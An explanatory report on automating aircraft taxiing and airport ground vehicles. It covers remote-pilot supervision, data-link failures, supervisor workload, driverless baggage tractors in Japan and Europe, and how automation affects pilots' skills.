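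A ground controller therefore hears a person read back the clearance, an advantage over the automatic readback in Boeing's auto-taxi system. But the remote pilot must then turn the spoken route into a command for the aircraft, and Joby has not explained how. FAA's *FactSheet Intelligent Guidance Taxi Platform* describes several possible methods from a separate project. In a 2022 demonstration, users could select a predefined route, type one in, or draw one on a screen with a finger or stylus. The FAA and NASA are also developing speech recognition to turn taxi instructions into text.

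Entering the route by hand allows a new kind of mistake. A supervisor could read back the correct taxiways and then select the wrong one, and the controller would not know until the aircraft turned. Speech recognition could help by comparing the entered route with the spoken clearance.

A radio signal covers the 2,323 miles in about 12 thousandths of a second, but the path through a satellite adds much more delay. Xwing used a Viasat network whose satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the equator, so a signal takes at least a quarter of a second to go up and come down. A remote pilot on such a link hears a gap in the conversation at least that late, and the reply takes as long again to reach the aircraft's radio. On a busy ground frequency, another pilot may already have started talking. The blocked call at LaGuardia shows that two people transmitting at once can cause more than brief irritation.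 Where they were available, Xwing also used direct radio links to ground antennas, which have less delay.

### What the remote pilot can see and command

The best public description of the equipment is Aviation Today's *Xwing CTO Talks Software Stack for Autonomous Cargo Aircraft*, from 2021. In it, Maxime Gariel, then Xwing's chief technology officer, said the system controlled the nose wheel and could brake the left and right wheels separately. Radar, lidar and cameras detected obstacles, and a receiver picked up the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The ground station received video and data on the aircraft's condition, and had its own receiver for traffic positions.

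Those receivers would not detect a fire truck like the one at LaGuardia, which broadcast no position, so the aircraft would have to find it with radar, lidar or cameras. Clouse (2024) says in an Air Force article, *AFWERX Autonomy Prime, Xwing partner for autonomous flight demonstration*, that the Caravan could avoid ground obstacles without human input. Joby has not published how far away the aircraft detects a vehicle, how often it misses one, or whether it recognises red stop bars and runway status lights. Nor has Joby shown what its remote pilots had on their screens during the crossing.

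Paul and Murphy call Xwing's arrangement "human-on-the-loop", in which the supervisor on the ground has no stick or rudder pedals and gives instructions that the aircraft carries out itself. Weitering saw this at Yolo County Airport in California, which has no control tower. The Caravan recognised the hold markings before the runway and stopped. Craig Milliard, supervising from a trailer, checked for traffic and released it. A computer voice then announced "Continuing taxi. Brake released" in the trailer and the safety pilot's headset, so Milliard and the safety pilot did not have to keep telling each other what the aircraft was doing.

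Joby has not said whether the remote pilot can order an immediate stop while the aircraft is taxiing. Such a command would help with a mistake that develops slowly, such as a turn onto the wrong taxiway, but much less with a baggage cart that pulls out in front of the aircraft. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the pilot needs three seconds to react and the command takes another quarter of a second, an aircraft at 10 knots covers about 18 metres before it starts to brake. Most of that delay is the pilot's reaction time, so a faster link would hardly help, and the aircraft has to deal with sudden obstacles itself.

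Joby's remote pilot was the pilot in command and had final authority over the aircraft, but could not touch the brakes. The safety pilot could, and had a direct view of the taxiway. Joby has not explained whether command would have passed to the safety pilot in a takeover, or how the remote pilot would have known that it had.

Control can also pass from one remote pilot to another. Xwing's communications system could transfer control between supervisors in the same room or at different sites, and Joby used two sites for the crossing. The air traffic controller would hear the same call sign before and after the transfer. If the first supervisor had accepted an instruction to hold short of a runway, the second would need to know about it before taking over. The safest time for a transfer would be while the aircraft was parked or in cruise.

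### When the data link fails on a taxiway

Paul and Murphy write that if the link to Xwing's aircraft were interrupted for long enough in flight, the aircraft would declare the link lost and follow a stored plan, either continuing along its route or diverting. The supervisor would receive a warning and could contact air traffic control by other means, presumably by telephone.

Joby has not published a plan for taxiing, and the plan for flight does not transfer well. A taxiing aircraft has nowhere to divert to. If it continued along its route, it might cross a runway, and stopping at once could leave it on one. A sensible plan would let the aircraft continue only within its existing clearance and make it stop before any runway. An aircraft already on a runway would leave it before stopping.

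The system that Weitering saw would meet part of this requirement, because it waited at the hold markings until a person released it. If the link failed before the release, the aircraft would presumably stay there. A failure after the release would be more dangerous. Suppose a controller clears the aircraft to cross, then notices a landing jet and calls "stop". The aircraft's radio would receive the call, but the failed link could not relay it to the remote supervisor, the only person who would understand it. The aircraft would keep moving unless its own sensors detected the jet.

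A link failure can also cut off the remote supervisor's radio, along with the video and the commands. A pilot in the cockpit who loses the radio can still see the traffic and brake, but the remote supervisor may be unable to do either, and a telephone call to the tower may take longer than the whole crossing.

Using several links makes this less likely. Terrain or the aircraft's movement may block one while another still works, and Xwing's software switched data between them. But a power failure at the ground station, or a fault in equipment that the links share, could disable all of them. The developer also has to choose how long an interruption must last before the aircraft treats the link as lost. A short limit would cause unnecessary stops on busy taxiways, but with a limit of ten seconds, an aircraft at 10 knots could move about 50 metres unsupervised.

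Joby has not said whether the link dropped during the crossing. If it had, the safety pilot could have braked and answered the radio, so the trip did not depend on the lost-link plan as an uncrewed flight would.

### What flights without a pilot would require

The Caravan has been flying as an experimental aircraft. Weitering reported in 2022 that Xwing was testing it under an FAA experimental certificate for research and development. *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (Szondy, 2026) also mentions an FAA experimental airworthiness certificate in its coverage of the crossing. Such a certificate lets a company test equipment that the FAA has not approved for ordinary service, but US rules generally bar experimental aircraft from carrying people or goods for payment.

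The certificate can come with other limits. In 2022 the FAA did not allow the Caravan to fly itself over densely populated areas, so the safety pilot flew it by hand near Concord, but the system taxied the aircraft back to the hangar after landing there. The 2026 trip began at the same airport with no control inputs from the safety pilot, so the FAA had probably relaxed this limit, or the aircraft took a route that complied with it. Joby has not published the conditions.

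Before Joby could carry cargo commercially without a pilot aboard, the FAA would have to approve the modified aircraft. Xwing planned to obtain supplemental type certificates, which approve changes to a design that is already certified. It intended to certify the system that detects and avoids traffic first, then the automatic flight controls and the connection between the two. Paul and Murphy add that the data links would be part of the certification. The company operating the aircraft would also need permission to run a cargo service without a pilot aboard. Xwing already had a cargo airline, but its pilots flew unmodified Caravans.

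Gariel described a possible shortcut in which the FAA would allow paid flights with uncertified equipment under strict limits, at first only on approved routes. This could suit an airport with little traffic and a simple taxi route better than one like Phoenix Deer Valley. Much of the safety case would then depend on the choice of route instead of the equipment.

Xwing expected certification by 2024 and commercial flights without pilots in 2025, but a safety pilot was still aboard in September 2026. Joby described a newer version of the system as "a significant step toward routine uncrewed operations", according to Urban Air Mobility News' *Joby reports first flight of the latest version of its Superpilot™*. When Weitering wrote, neither the FAA nor other regulators had confirmed how they would certify an airliner or air taxi to carry passengers without a pilot.

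### One supervisor for several aircraft

A remote pilot who watches only one aircraft does not reduce the number of pilots an airline needs, so Xwing planned for each person to supervise several flights. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a four-seat electric air taxi with no pilot aboard, describes this job in more detail in *Creating a New Role in Aviation*.

Wisk's "multi-vehicle supervisor" starts and monitors each flight and talks to air traffic control. The aircraft avoids other traffic and responds to system failures by itself. The supervisor can send it to another landing site, change its route when a controller asks, or order an immediate precautionary landing. The aircraft carries out these commands itself and, as with Xwing's system, the supervisor has no controls for flying it by hand.

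The argument for this arrangement is that the machine handles the frequent and urgent tasks, while the person handles rare, complicated ones. If the division works, most aircraft need no attention at any given moment, and one person can look after several. Wisk expects lower costs and points out that the job could be open to people who cannot qualify as airline pilots, such as wheelchair users. It also says that computers already perform about 93% of the functions on an airliner, but that figure does not show how often the other 7% are urgent.

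One objection is that two aircraft may need help at once. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can control effectively "fanout". The simplest way to estimate it is from the share of a person's time each robot takes. If a taxiing aircraft needs its supervisor for 5% of the time, or 36 seconds of a 12-minute taxi, one person could in theory supervise 20. The table, which assumes that aircraft need help at random, independent moments, shows why that estimate is too high.

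| Aircraft per supervisor | Chance that two or more need help at a given moment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 8.6% |
| 20 | 26% |

Supervisors are less likely to be overloaded if they share their aircraft. If four supervisors each have five aircraft of their own, there is a nearly 9% chance at any moment that at least one of them has two or more aircraft needing help. If any of the four can help any of the 20 aircraft, there are too few supervisors only when five or more aircraft need help at once, which happens about 0.26% of the time.

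*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) analyses this kind of sharing for self-driving cars joining a motorway. The system calls a supervisor only if the car and another vehicle could both reach the merging point within the next few seconds. The paper allows 5 to 8 seconds for the supervisor to take control and considers reliability of up to 99.9999%. To have enough supervisors available 99.9999% of the time, the 20 aircraft in the example would need eight. If each aircraft needed help only 1% of the time, five would be enough.

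Hickert and colleagues conclude that preventing the need for help is more effective than adding supervisors. In their model, cars that make room for one another need help so much less often that each supervisor can cover more cars as the number of automated cars grows. Aircraft approaching a taxiway junction could cooperate in a similar way, especially with a central planner like ASTAIR's. But the result is theoretical and concerns cars whose supervisors take over the driving, so it does not establish how many aircraft one person can safely supervise.

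The assumption that problems arise independently is also doubtful at an airport. A thunderstorm or a change of runway affects every taxiing aircraft at the same time, and each may need a new clearance. A supervisor with aircraft at two airports would have to follow two ground frequencies and could not answer both controllers at once. An aircraft on the ground can stop and wait, as a remotely supervised baggage tractor can, but it may block the aircraft behind it on the taxiway.

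Wisk has tested how supervisors, both pilots and non-pilots, handle several air traffic control commands for different aircraft. It has withheld the findings and gives no number of aircraft per supervisor. Joby's crossing involved a single aircraft, so it does not help settle that number either.

### Machines that interpret pilots' radio calls

Much of a supervisor's work is listening to the radio, so software that understood the calls could let one person cover more aircraft. It could also let an aircraft respond to a call after its link had failed. Understanding the calls is harder at the about nine in ten US airports that have no control tower, where pilots announce their own positions and plans instead of receiving instructions.

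*Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for airports without control towers. The team built it at the Georgia Institute of Technology and presented it at a robotics conference in June 2026. A speech recognition model transcribes each radio call, and a language model identifies the aircraft that made it and labels the pilot's intention, such as landing on runway 8. Another network combines this label with 11 seconds of the aircraft's recent movement to predict where it will be two minutes later.

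Pilots often identify themselves by only the aircraft's model or part of its registration. The researchers therefore give the language model a list of nearby aircraft with their types and positions, along with local terms and 50 labelled examples. In a test on 250 recorded calls, this context made a large difference.

| Measure | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| Words transcribed wrongly | 34% | 61% |
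| Speaker identified correctly | 94.8% | 63.6% |
| Intention labelled correctly | 82.8% | 32.8% |

The new system's average prediction error was 0.49 km on a week of data from Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport, compared with 1.39 km for an older model that does not use radio calls. Removing the intention labels from the new system, which is a fairer test of how much the calls help, increased its error by about 0.6 km.

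Georgia Tech's *listening radio calls helps autonomous aircraft better predict where human pilots are* (2026) presents the result as an improvement on the state of the art. In the paper's own comparison, however, the new system had errors of about 0.7 km on two other weeks of data, while the GooDFlight model had reported 0.40 and 0.48 km without using radio calls. Combining the two methods might work better, but GooDFlight's code is not public. Each score also counts only the closest of ten predictions, which makes the errors look smaller. Even so, the 0.49 km average is slightly more than the 457-metre separation that proposed standards would require near an airport.

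The takeoff and landing labels are the most useful for taxiing. When an aircraft is waiting at the hold line, they can indicate whether another is about to use the runway. But the system mislabels about one call in six, and some light aircraft have no radio. It also puts most ground movements under "other intent", so it is not designed to distinguish an aircraft that is holding short from one that is about to cross. The researchers have tested it at only one airport and have not yet used it to guide an aircraft.

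It could be useful sooner as a warning system. Sangeetha suggests that a computer could monitor the radio and the traffic and alert pilots before an accident. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) takes a similar approach, giving an AI model the airport chart, weather, aircraft positions and transcribed calls. In one example, at Half Moon Bay in California, one aircraft is flying straight in to runway 30 while another is circling to land on it. A person supervising several aircraft could easily miss such a conflict in a stream of routine calls.

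Georgia Tech's researchers have not yet solved the reverse problem of making an aircraft announce its own plans. At Yolo, a person on the ground could talk to other pilots through the Caravan's radio. If the link failed while an uncrewed aircraft was crossing a runway there, the aircraft would need to warn other pilots itself. A recorded message with its call sign and position might be enough for that warning.

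## Driverless baggage tractors and other airport vehicles

Joby's remote pilot had a safety pilot in the cockpit as backup, but the tractors that have towed cargo and baggage at Tokyo's Haneda and Narita airports since December 2025 have nobody aboard. A tractor is much easier to leave unattended than an aircraft. At the stronger braking rate in the Darmstadt experiment, a tractor travelling at 12 km/h stops in about 5 metres, whereas an airliner at 30 knots needs about 100. Even so, few airports use tractors with nobody aboard. The German logistics institute Fraunhofer IML (2025) counted 61 cases of autonomous cargo vehicles at airports in 15 countries since 2017, mainly tests and demonstrations.

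### Trials at Schiphol and Brussels

During the pandemic, Schiphol tested a self-driving baggage tractor with KLM's ground handling division. TLD, which also builds TaxiBot, made the vehicle, and EasyMile supplied the software. The tractor first drove in a separate area that simulated the baggage process. The next planned step was to drive it through normal traffic on a fixed route from the baggage area to an aircraft stand. A safety operator rode along throughout to stop it if necessary.

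In a later trial, two electric buses made by Ohmio carried cleaning and ground handling staff along a fixed route, up to eight at a time, on trips of about five minutes. Schiphol reported that 89% of the staff who used the buses were willing to ride them again. This suggests that the ride was comfortable, but passengers cannot easily judge how reliably a bus detects obstacles. Neither announcement includes the number of times a person had to intervene.

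Brussels Airport began testing a driverless cargo tractor in August 2026. According to newmobility.news' *Brussels Airport tests autonomous e-tractor for cargo transport* (2026), it can tow four trailers at up to 12 km/h on four set routes between the warehouses and the apron, using satellite navigation and laser sensors. The tests run outside peak hours, always with a trained operator aboard, so the tractor does not yet save labour. Aviation Business News' *Brussels Airport trials self-driving electric tow tractor in cargo zone* adds that several cargo handlers are learning to work safely around it.

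Safety is one of the reasons for the trial. newmobility.news cites an estimate of 27,000 accidents and incidents on aprons worldwide each year, causing 243,000 injuries. Nine injuries per accident is hard to believe, so the two figures probably do not cover the same events. The article also cites a 2016 IATA study that found ground support equipment causes 47% of ground damage to aircraft. Much of that damage presumably happens beside the aircraft, so a driverless tractor that mostly travels to and from a warehouse would prevent little of it.

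### Tractors without drivers at Haneda and Narita

Japan's two largest airlines, All Nippon Airways (ANA) and Japan Airlines, began regular service with driverless baggage tractors on 15 December 2025. The transport ministry (MLIT) classes the tractors as Level 4 in its announcement, *空港制限区域内における搬送用車両の自動運転レベル４が実用化！* (2025). At Level 4, the system does all the driving under set conditions, with no driver aboard. At Level 3, a person sits in the vehicle, watches constantly and takes over when necessary. These levels come from a classification for road vehicles and are separate from EASA's AI levels.

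The table compares the trials with the fleets in Japan Airlines and ANA's *トーイングトラクターに関する実装状況* (2026), a status report from August.

| Deployment | Vehicles | Load and route | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiphol tractor | 1 | Baggage, from the baggage area to a stand | Operator aboard |
| Schiphol buses | 2 | Staff, between workplaces | Not stated |
| Brussels | 1 | Cargo, on four routes between warehouses and apron | Operator aboard |
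| ANA at Haneda | 6 | Cargo, from a warehouse to three stands | Remote supervisor |
| Japan Airlines at Haneda | 1 | Small cargo, between two cargo areas | Remote supervisor |
| Japan Airlines at Narita | 1 | Golf bags and other long items, between two terminal buildings | Remote supervisor |

ANA's route is 1.5 km long and takes about seven minutes, an average of 13 km/h. The tractor works out its position using lidar, satellite positioning, pattern matching of the road surface, and magnetic markers along the route. Six laser sensors scan for obstacles. When the tractor approaches a junction, ANA's fleet software contacts the airport's traffic system, which changes the lights in the tractor's favour. According to Telematics Wire, cameras also cover blind spots and send video to the supervisors.

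Between 14 October and 26 December 2025, the tractors made 1,044 one-way runs with no accidents or flight delays, according to ANA's *自動運転レベル４ 貨物無人搬送の実用化開始について* (2026). With so few runs, the true accident rate could still be as high as about one in 350 runs, at the 95% confidence level. The tractors completed 99.1% of the runs automatically. Staff reported two near misses, which ANA attributed to a lack of awareness among the people involved.

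The August report covers December to May, when the tractors made 1,791 runs and people had to step in 47 times, or once every 38 runs. Every stop happened because another vehicle or piece of equipment was standing on the route or moved into it. For example, a fuel truck had parked at the entrance to a stand, and a bus had ignored a traffic signal. ANA counts no malfunctions, but a tractor that cannot get past a parked truck still needs someone to come and drive it.

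The fleet averaged only about 11 runs a day. A round trip took half an hour, so the fleet replaced less than three hours of a driver's work a day. The low volume also kept interventions infrequent. At the same rate per run, a fleet making 500 runs a day would need help 13 times a day.

### From an attendant to remote supervision

ANA began trials at Saga and Chubu airports in 2019, six years before the service started. False alarms were a major problem in the meantime. In an early Japan Airlines trial, described in MLIT's *令和４、５年度 自動運転トーイングトラクター実証実験 結果・計画* (2023), a tractor stopped 166 times for obstacles that were not there. Rain or a wet road caused 161 of these stops. An attendant can clear a false alarm in seconds, but without an attendant, a supervisor has to check the video and restart the tractor, or send someone to it.

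The best published evidence for removing the attendant comes from AiRO, which makes the Japan Airlines tractor at Haneda. In AiRO's 2023 trial, the driver took control 65 times in 136 km. After an accident that November, the company reworked the tractor's positioning and steering and added an emergency stop function. AiRO's *自動運転トーイングトラクター実証実験報告* (2025) describes the next trial, in autumn 2024, when the tractor covered 340 km in 200 round trips. The driver took control 40 times, including 18 times in the first 31 round trips and only four in the last 83.

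AiRO considered one override in about 20 round trips stable enough to move on to Level 4 testing, after making further changes and passing the ministry's test. The trend supports that decision, but the number of overrides is an imperfect measure of safety. Some overrides were unnecessary because the operator wanted a wider margin than the tractor needed. Another happened because the tractor was set to give way and could not respond when a human driver waved it ahead. A more serious one happened because the tractor did not check far enough along the oncoming lane before turning right. The 2024 count includes only overrides that AiRO thought worth analysing, so the improvement since 2023 may be smaller than it looks.

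In July 2024, the ministry announced the first trial at a Japanese airport with no driver aboard (MLIT, *国内空港で初めて、貨物搬送の自動化に向けて自動運転レベル４でのトーイングトラクターの試験運用を実施*, 2024). ANA's trial that month revealed further problems with rain and equipment in the way at the stands. When the airline tested new routes into the stands the following February, it put a person back in the driver's seat (ANA, *自動運転トーイングトラクター実証実験報告*, 2025). A tractor that can drive alone on one route may therefore need an attendant on another.

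MLIT's *運用ルールＷＧ（ガイダンス等改正検討）* (2024) sets out the formal steps. The tractor first has to pass a test on a mock course, then test runs on its real route at Level 3 and Level 4. It should behave about as well as a vehicle with a driver. This standard is sensible, but the document sets no maximum rate of overrides or missed obstacles, so much depends on the airport operator's judgement.

Later airports can move faster. At Fukuoka, Japan Airlines began testing with a driver in April 2026 and started Level 4 tests in July.

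### What a remote supervisor does

An undated draft of the ministry's requirements, MLIT's *レベル４自動運行事業者承認チェックリスト案*, says the remote supervisor's equipment must receive live video from the tractor. The equipment does not have to display the video constantly, so the supervisor need not watch a screen all the time. If the video or sound fails, lags badly or becomes unclear, the equipment must alert the supervisor at once. The supervisor must also have a way to end automated driving immediately, such as a stop control within easy reach.

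The draft distinguishes remote operation (commands such as start and stop) from remote driving (steering and braking from a distance), and does not require remote driving. Without it, a supervisor can hold a tractor at a junction but cannot steer it around a parked truck, so the operator must also have someone ready to go to the vehicle. The draft sets no time limit for getting there, but the airport must check that the journey would be reasonably short.

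The draft does not limit the number of tractors per supervisor either. It requires the operator to have at least two people if the same person supervises several vehicles and also goes out to them, but otherwise sets no staffing level. The reports from ANA and Japan Airlines do not give their ratios. With one intervention in 38 runs, a supervisor could probably watch several tractors if someone else was available to free them. The two airlines are considering shared supervisors and responders, which would make better use of both, for the reasons given for remotely supervised aircraft.

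A lost connection is simpler to handle for a tractor than for an aircraft. MLIT's *自動運転L4相当の導入に向けた今後の課題と対応策（運用ルール）* (2024) proposes that a tractor stop immediately if it loses all communication, and that the supervisor stop it if only the video fails and does not recover. Vehicles that can keep themselves safe without the link are exempt. Stopping at once is usually safe on a service road, but a stopped tractor could block a fire truck, so operators have to mark in advance the places where it must not stop.

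### Work that stays with people

ANA's driverless tractors automate only the driving, which saves the airline a driver's half-hour round trip. Workers at the warehouse still connect the loaded trailers and detach them when the tractor returns. At the aircraft, people who drive other tractors now load and unload the driverless tractor's cargo as well as their own, taking on some of the work its driver used to do.

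Dennis van Kleef, Schiphol's head of baggage, said that "jobs remain, even with autonomous technology", and that the technology could take over work that is physically demanding or hard to recruit for. Tractor drivers may be hard to recruit, but the heavy part of the job is lifting bags and cargo, which people still do when the tractors are driverless.

Other drivers have new duties too. Under the ministry's 2024 plan, a driver with right of way at a junction without signals should slow down and let a driverless tractor through if it has already started to enter. Pedestrians should keep away from its route. Japan Airlines wants everyone to park inside the marked bays, because a vehicle over the line can stop a tractor. These requests are reasonable, but they make the automation depend on the behaviour of people who do not operate it, and they make it less fair to blame a near miss only on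 someone's lack of awareness.

JFAS, a Japanese group of aviation unions that campaigns on safety, said in its *2025年総合安全要請 I. グランドハンドリング* (2025) that staff were uneasy because nobody had told them how the vehicles performed or how airports planned to use them. It asked the authorities to publish both. The tractors rely on nearby workers to give way and to recover them, so informing those workers is part of making the tractors safe.

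Weather still limits where the tractors can work. In a 2024 trial, AiRO showed that its tractor could drive in light rain, up to 5 mm an hour, but the company had not yet tested it in heavier rain. Snow is harder to handle because it can look like an obstacle, scatter the laser beams, cover the satellite antenna and lengthen the braking distance. ANA plans to test one tractor at New Chitose, a snowy airport in northern Japan. Until it solves these problems, ANA will need people who can drive when it snows.

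ANA has identified less obvious hazards on a planned 7 km route at Narita, including tunnels that block satellite signals, puddles, and weeds that the sensors could mistake for obstacles. Wind from a helicopter could also tip over the cargo. The airline proposed magnetic markers for the tunnels and regular weeding, but had no solution yet for the helicopters or for fire engines that cross the route.

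Aircraft are the biggest limit on where driverless tractors can operate. ANA's tractors cannot yet cross taxiways or use the vehicle lanes behind parked aircraft, because their own sensors are not enough there. An aircraft may be about to push back into the lane, or its engine blast may endanger a vehicle. According to the Japanese logistics company Logisteed, the tractor routes planned so far avoid places where aircraft move. In AiRO's 2023 trial, a driver checked for aircraft at a stop line on a taxiway before restarting the tractor. Replacing this check would require cameras and information from air traffic control, which Japan Airlines wants for its expansion at Narita.

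### KLM and the people at the wingtips

Some ground workers are there only to watch for obstacles. KLM tows empty aircraft in and out of its maintenance hangars at Schiphol, and at Hangar 12 a driver steers an electric tug, the Mototok, by remote control. *Enabling Autonomy in Aircraft Towing Operations* (Bhat, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines how KLM could automate more of this work. KLM is short of staff, and each tow takes six people, including walkers at the wings and tail who tell the driver whether the aircraft is clear of obstacles.

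The walkers can judge gaps that the driver cannot see well from near the nose. Bhat proposes replacing them with sensors that would report what they detect to the driver, who would still control the tug and decide whether to continue or stop. The driver would then rely on a machine for the information behind each of those decisions.

To find out how drivers use the walkers' reports, Bhat built a scale model of the towing area with 3D-printed parts and used cameras to reproduce the views of the driver and a walker. The driver faced difficult situations that normal training does not cover, some with several reports at once, and was then interviewed. The driver's decisions depended heavily on trust in the walkers. In the resulting decision model, the driver can decide immediately if the reports match, but if they conflict, the driver seeks confirmation, looks again and combines the information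 before deciding.

It would be difficult for sensors to replace the walker in that second case. A driver can ask a walker to check again, and knows from experience how reliable that colleague is. With a distance reading or a green light, the driver can neither get a second check nor judge reliability, unless the system also shows the wingtip and how certain its measurement is. Drivers could also become complacent about sensors that nearly always work.

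Bhat involved very few drivers (two in the first interviews), so the results are better for deciding what to test than for judging whether the change is safe. Bhat recommends measuring trust in the sensors before KLM relies on them, and using the model to train drivers. Bhat also argues that companies should consult workers before choosing the technology. KLM could follow both recommendations by running the sensors alongside the walkers for a time and comparing their reports, which would also show what the sensors miss.

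### Rules and responsibility

The tractor in Brussels has CE certification under the EU's Machinery Directive, which covers the safety of the machine but not where it may drive among aircraft or who has to watch it. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, set rules for those questions on 1 January 2025, when it added a chapter on automated vehicles to *空港運用業務指針* (2005), its guideline for running airports.

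Under the plan for that chapter, an operator needs approval of its vehicle, its suitability as an organisation, and its routes and procedures. The remote supervisor and the person who goes out to a stopped tractor both need an airport driving permit, even if the supervisor never enters the airfield. A tractor driving itself must show a green light, which changes to red or purple when something goes wrong.

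The rules and proposals are strictest about places where other traffic is hard to detect or a mistake could endanger people or aircraft.

| Place or vehicle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Any vehicle running at Level 3 | A driver must be aboard, even if someone can also stop the vehicle remotely |
| Blind spots | A supervisor uses airport cameras and controls when the vehicle starts and stops; without cameras, the route must avoid them |
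| Lanes that aircraft cross during pushback | A remote supervisor must watch constantly |
| Runways, taxiways and other controlled areas | Entry requires permission and constant direct contact with air traffic control |
| Passenger buses | The January 2024 proposal requires an attendant to unlock the doors in an emergency; the undated draft lets passengers do it |

The pushback condition comes from the 2024 plan. The ministry also considered having ground crew block the lane with cones, but it worried that they might not stay by the lane and that the task would become an obligation for them. Under the guideline, as at LaGuardia, red warning lights override a controller's permission to enter a runway. A driverless tractor would need to detect those lights or have a supervisor who could.

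Responsibility for operating the tractors is clearer than responsibility for the system as a whole. When several companies in a group share the work, the one ultimately responsible for it must obtain the approval. But the tractors also depend on traffic lights and cameras that the government installed at Haneda. If a camera failed to detect an aircraft's engine blast and the supervisor then let a tractor drive into it, the airline, the camera's supplier and the airport could blame one another. In January 2024 the ministry listed responsibility for shared equipment as unresolved. A participant raised it again that December, according to MLIT's *第19回空港制限区域内における自動走行の実現に向けた検討委員会 議事概要* (2024), and the developer of the blast detection system replied that it was still collecting data and discussing improvements with Japan Airlines. If the two airlines later share supervisors, they will also have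 to agree who is responsible for a mistake when one airline's employee is supervising the other's tractor.

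## What changes in pilots' duties and skills

The former driver of a driverless tractor has no part in the trip, but pilots keep some duties during automated taxiing because someone must still be responsible for the aircraft. The table compares who does what in five of the cases, and its last row assumes today's rules on the pilot in command.

| | Manual taxiing | TaxiBot | Airbus's Optimate | ASTAIR's concept | Joby's flight |
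|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | Captain | Driver during pushback, then captain | Software or a pilot | A pilot, a tug driver or the vehicle itself | Software aboard |
| Plans the route | Ground controller | Ground controller | Ground controller; in some tests software proposed a route | Software, within limits a controller sets | Ground controller; the remote pilot passes the route to the aircraft |
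| Watches for danger | Pilots and controller | Pilots, driver and controller | Sensors, pilots and controller | Software, controller, and pilots or drivers | Sensors, remote pilot, safety pilot and controller |
| Talks to controllers | First officer | First officer | Pilots, with an assistant that interprets clearances | Software sends routine clearances; people use the radio if it fails | Remote pilot, through the aircraft's radio |
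| Can stop the vehicle | Pilots | Pilots; the driver in an emergency | Software and pilots | Whoever has the brakes; others can only order a stop | Software and safety pilot; Joby has not said whether the remote pilot can order an immediate stop |
| Bears legal responsibility | Captain | Captain | Captain, when the system is on an aircraft | Captain for the aircraft; unsettled for the software's clearances | Remote pilot, as pilot in command |

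### Responsibility without control

During an ordinary taxi, the captain is responsible for the aircraft and can stop it at once. Pushback has long been an exception because the tug driver steers. The aviation industry has tolerated this because pushback is short and slow, and the captain is talking to someone who can see the tail. Automated taxiing would extend the arrangement to the whole route, at much higher speeds.

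With Optimate, the captain can still see the taxiway and brake, but may not have time to intervene, because a steering error at 20 knots can leave too few seconds to react. Joby's remote pilot was in command from another building, while the safety pilot, who was not in command, could apply the brakes. Under ASTAIR's concept, a captain could be responsible for an aircraft moving at a speed chosen by software, for reasons shown only on the controller's screen. The project's proposals for dividing that liability would not by themselves change the captain's legal position.

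The international rule does not distinguish between software and a first officer, whom the captain can watch, question and overrule. For software, a fairer test would be whether a competent pilot in the same position could have noticed the error and stopped the aircraft. Investigators and courts may well apply that test, but it is not in the wording of the rule.

The first officer's job may change more than the captain's. Software that interprets clearances and plans routes takes over most of the first officer's work with the radio and chart, and automatic steering takes over from the captain. In an aircraft with both, the two pilots would have the same job, monitoring. Two people watching the same display are probably less than twice as effective as one, because each may rely on the other.

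### Bainbridge's argument

Monitoring automation is harder than it looks. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the human part of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts.

According to this argument, designers may automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which in practice means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

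Taking over requires skill, and physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how far to move a control and when. An operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own input caused the odd response. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results.

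The operator also lacks a current picture of what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on much less information. The machine has probably failed because something unusual is happening, so that person needs more skill than average, though they may have less.

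Monitoring is also difficult because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm is therefore needed to detect such events, and someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. The operator also cannot check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice from ordinary work. The problem can stay hidden for years because the first people to supervise an automated process learned to run it by hand. Their successors will not have that experience.

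Automation could leave captains with little practice at taxiing, as a rough calculation shows. A short-haul captain who makes 400 flights a year taxis about 800 times, counting departures and arrivals. If software handled 99% of those taxis, the captain would do eight by hand. A long-haul captain with 60 flights a year would do about one. These would be the taxis the software could not manage, perhaps because of snow, a failed sensor or a taxiway closed that morning.

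The argument is weaker for taxiing than for flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive, and gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that has to keep running. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, although someone still has to move it if it is blocking a taxiway. A taxi also tends to be shorter than the half-hour limit on attention, but people still stop monitoring a machine that has been reliable for a long time.

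### Experiments on pilots' flying skills

Airline pilots have supervised autopilots for decades, so their flying skills are a partial test of Bainbridge's argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to Inside Science, testers sitting behind the pilots changed the level of automation, introduced failures and graded the results.

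Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It* reports that pilots' hand control and instrument scanning remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The experiment compared automatic flight, manual control, and manual control from raw instrument data. According to the foundation, the researchers measured the share of tasks in which a pilot made at least one operationally significant error, such as straying too far from the required speed, altitude or course.

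Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike, because people learn them by repetition and keep them once learned well. Cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation. If this is right, Bainbridge's premise about knowledge is sounder than her premise about physical skill.

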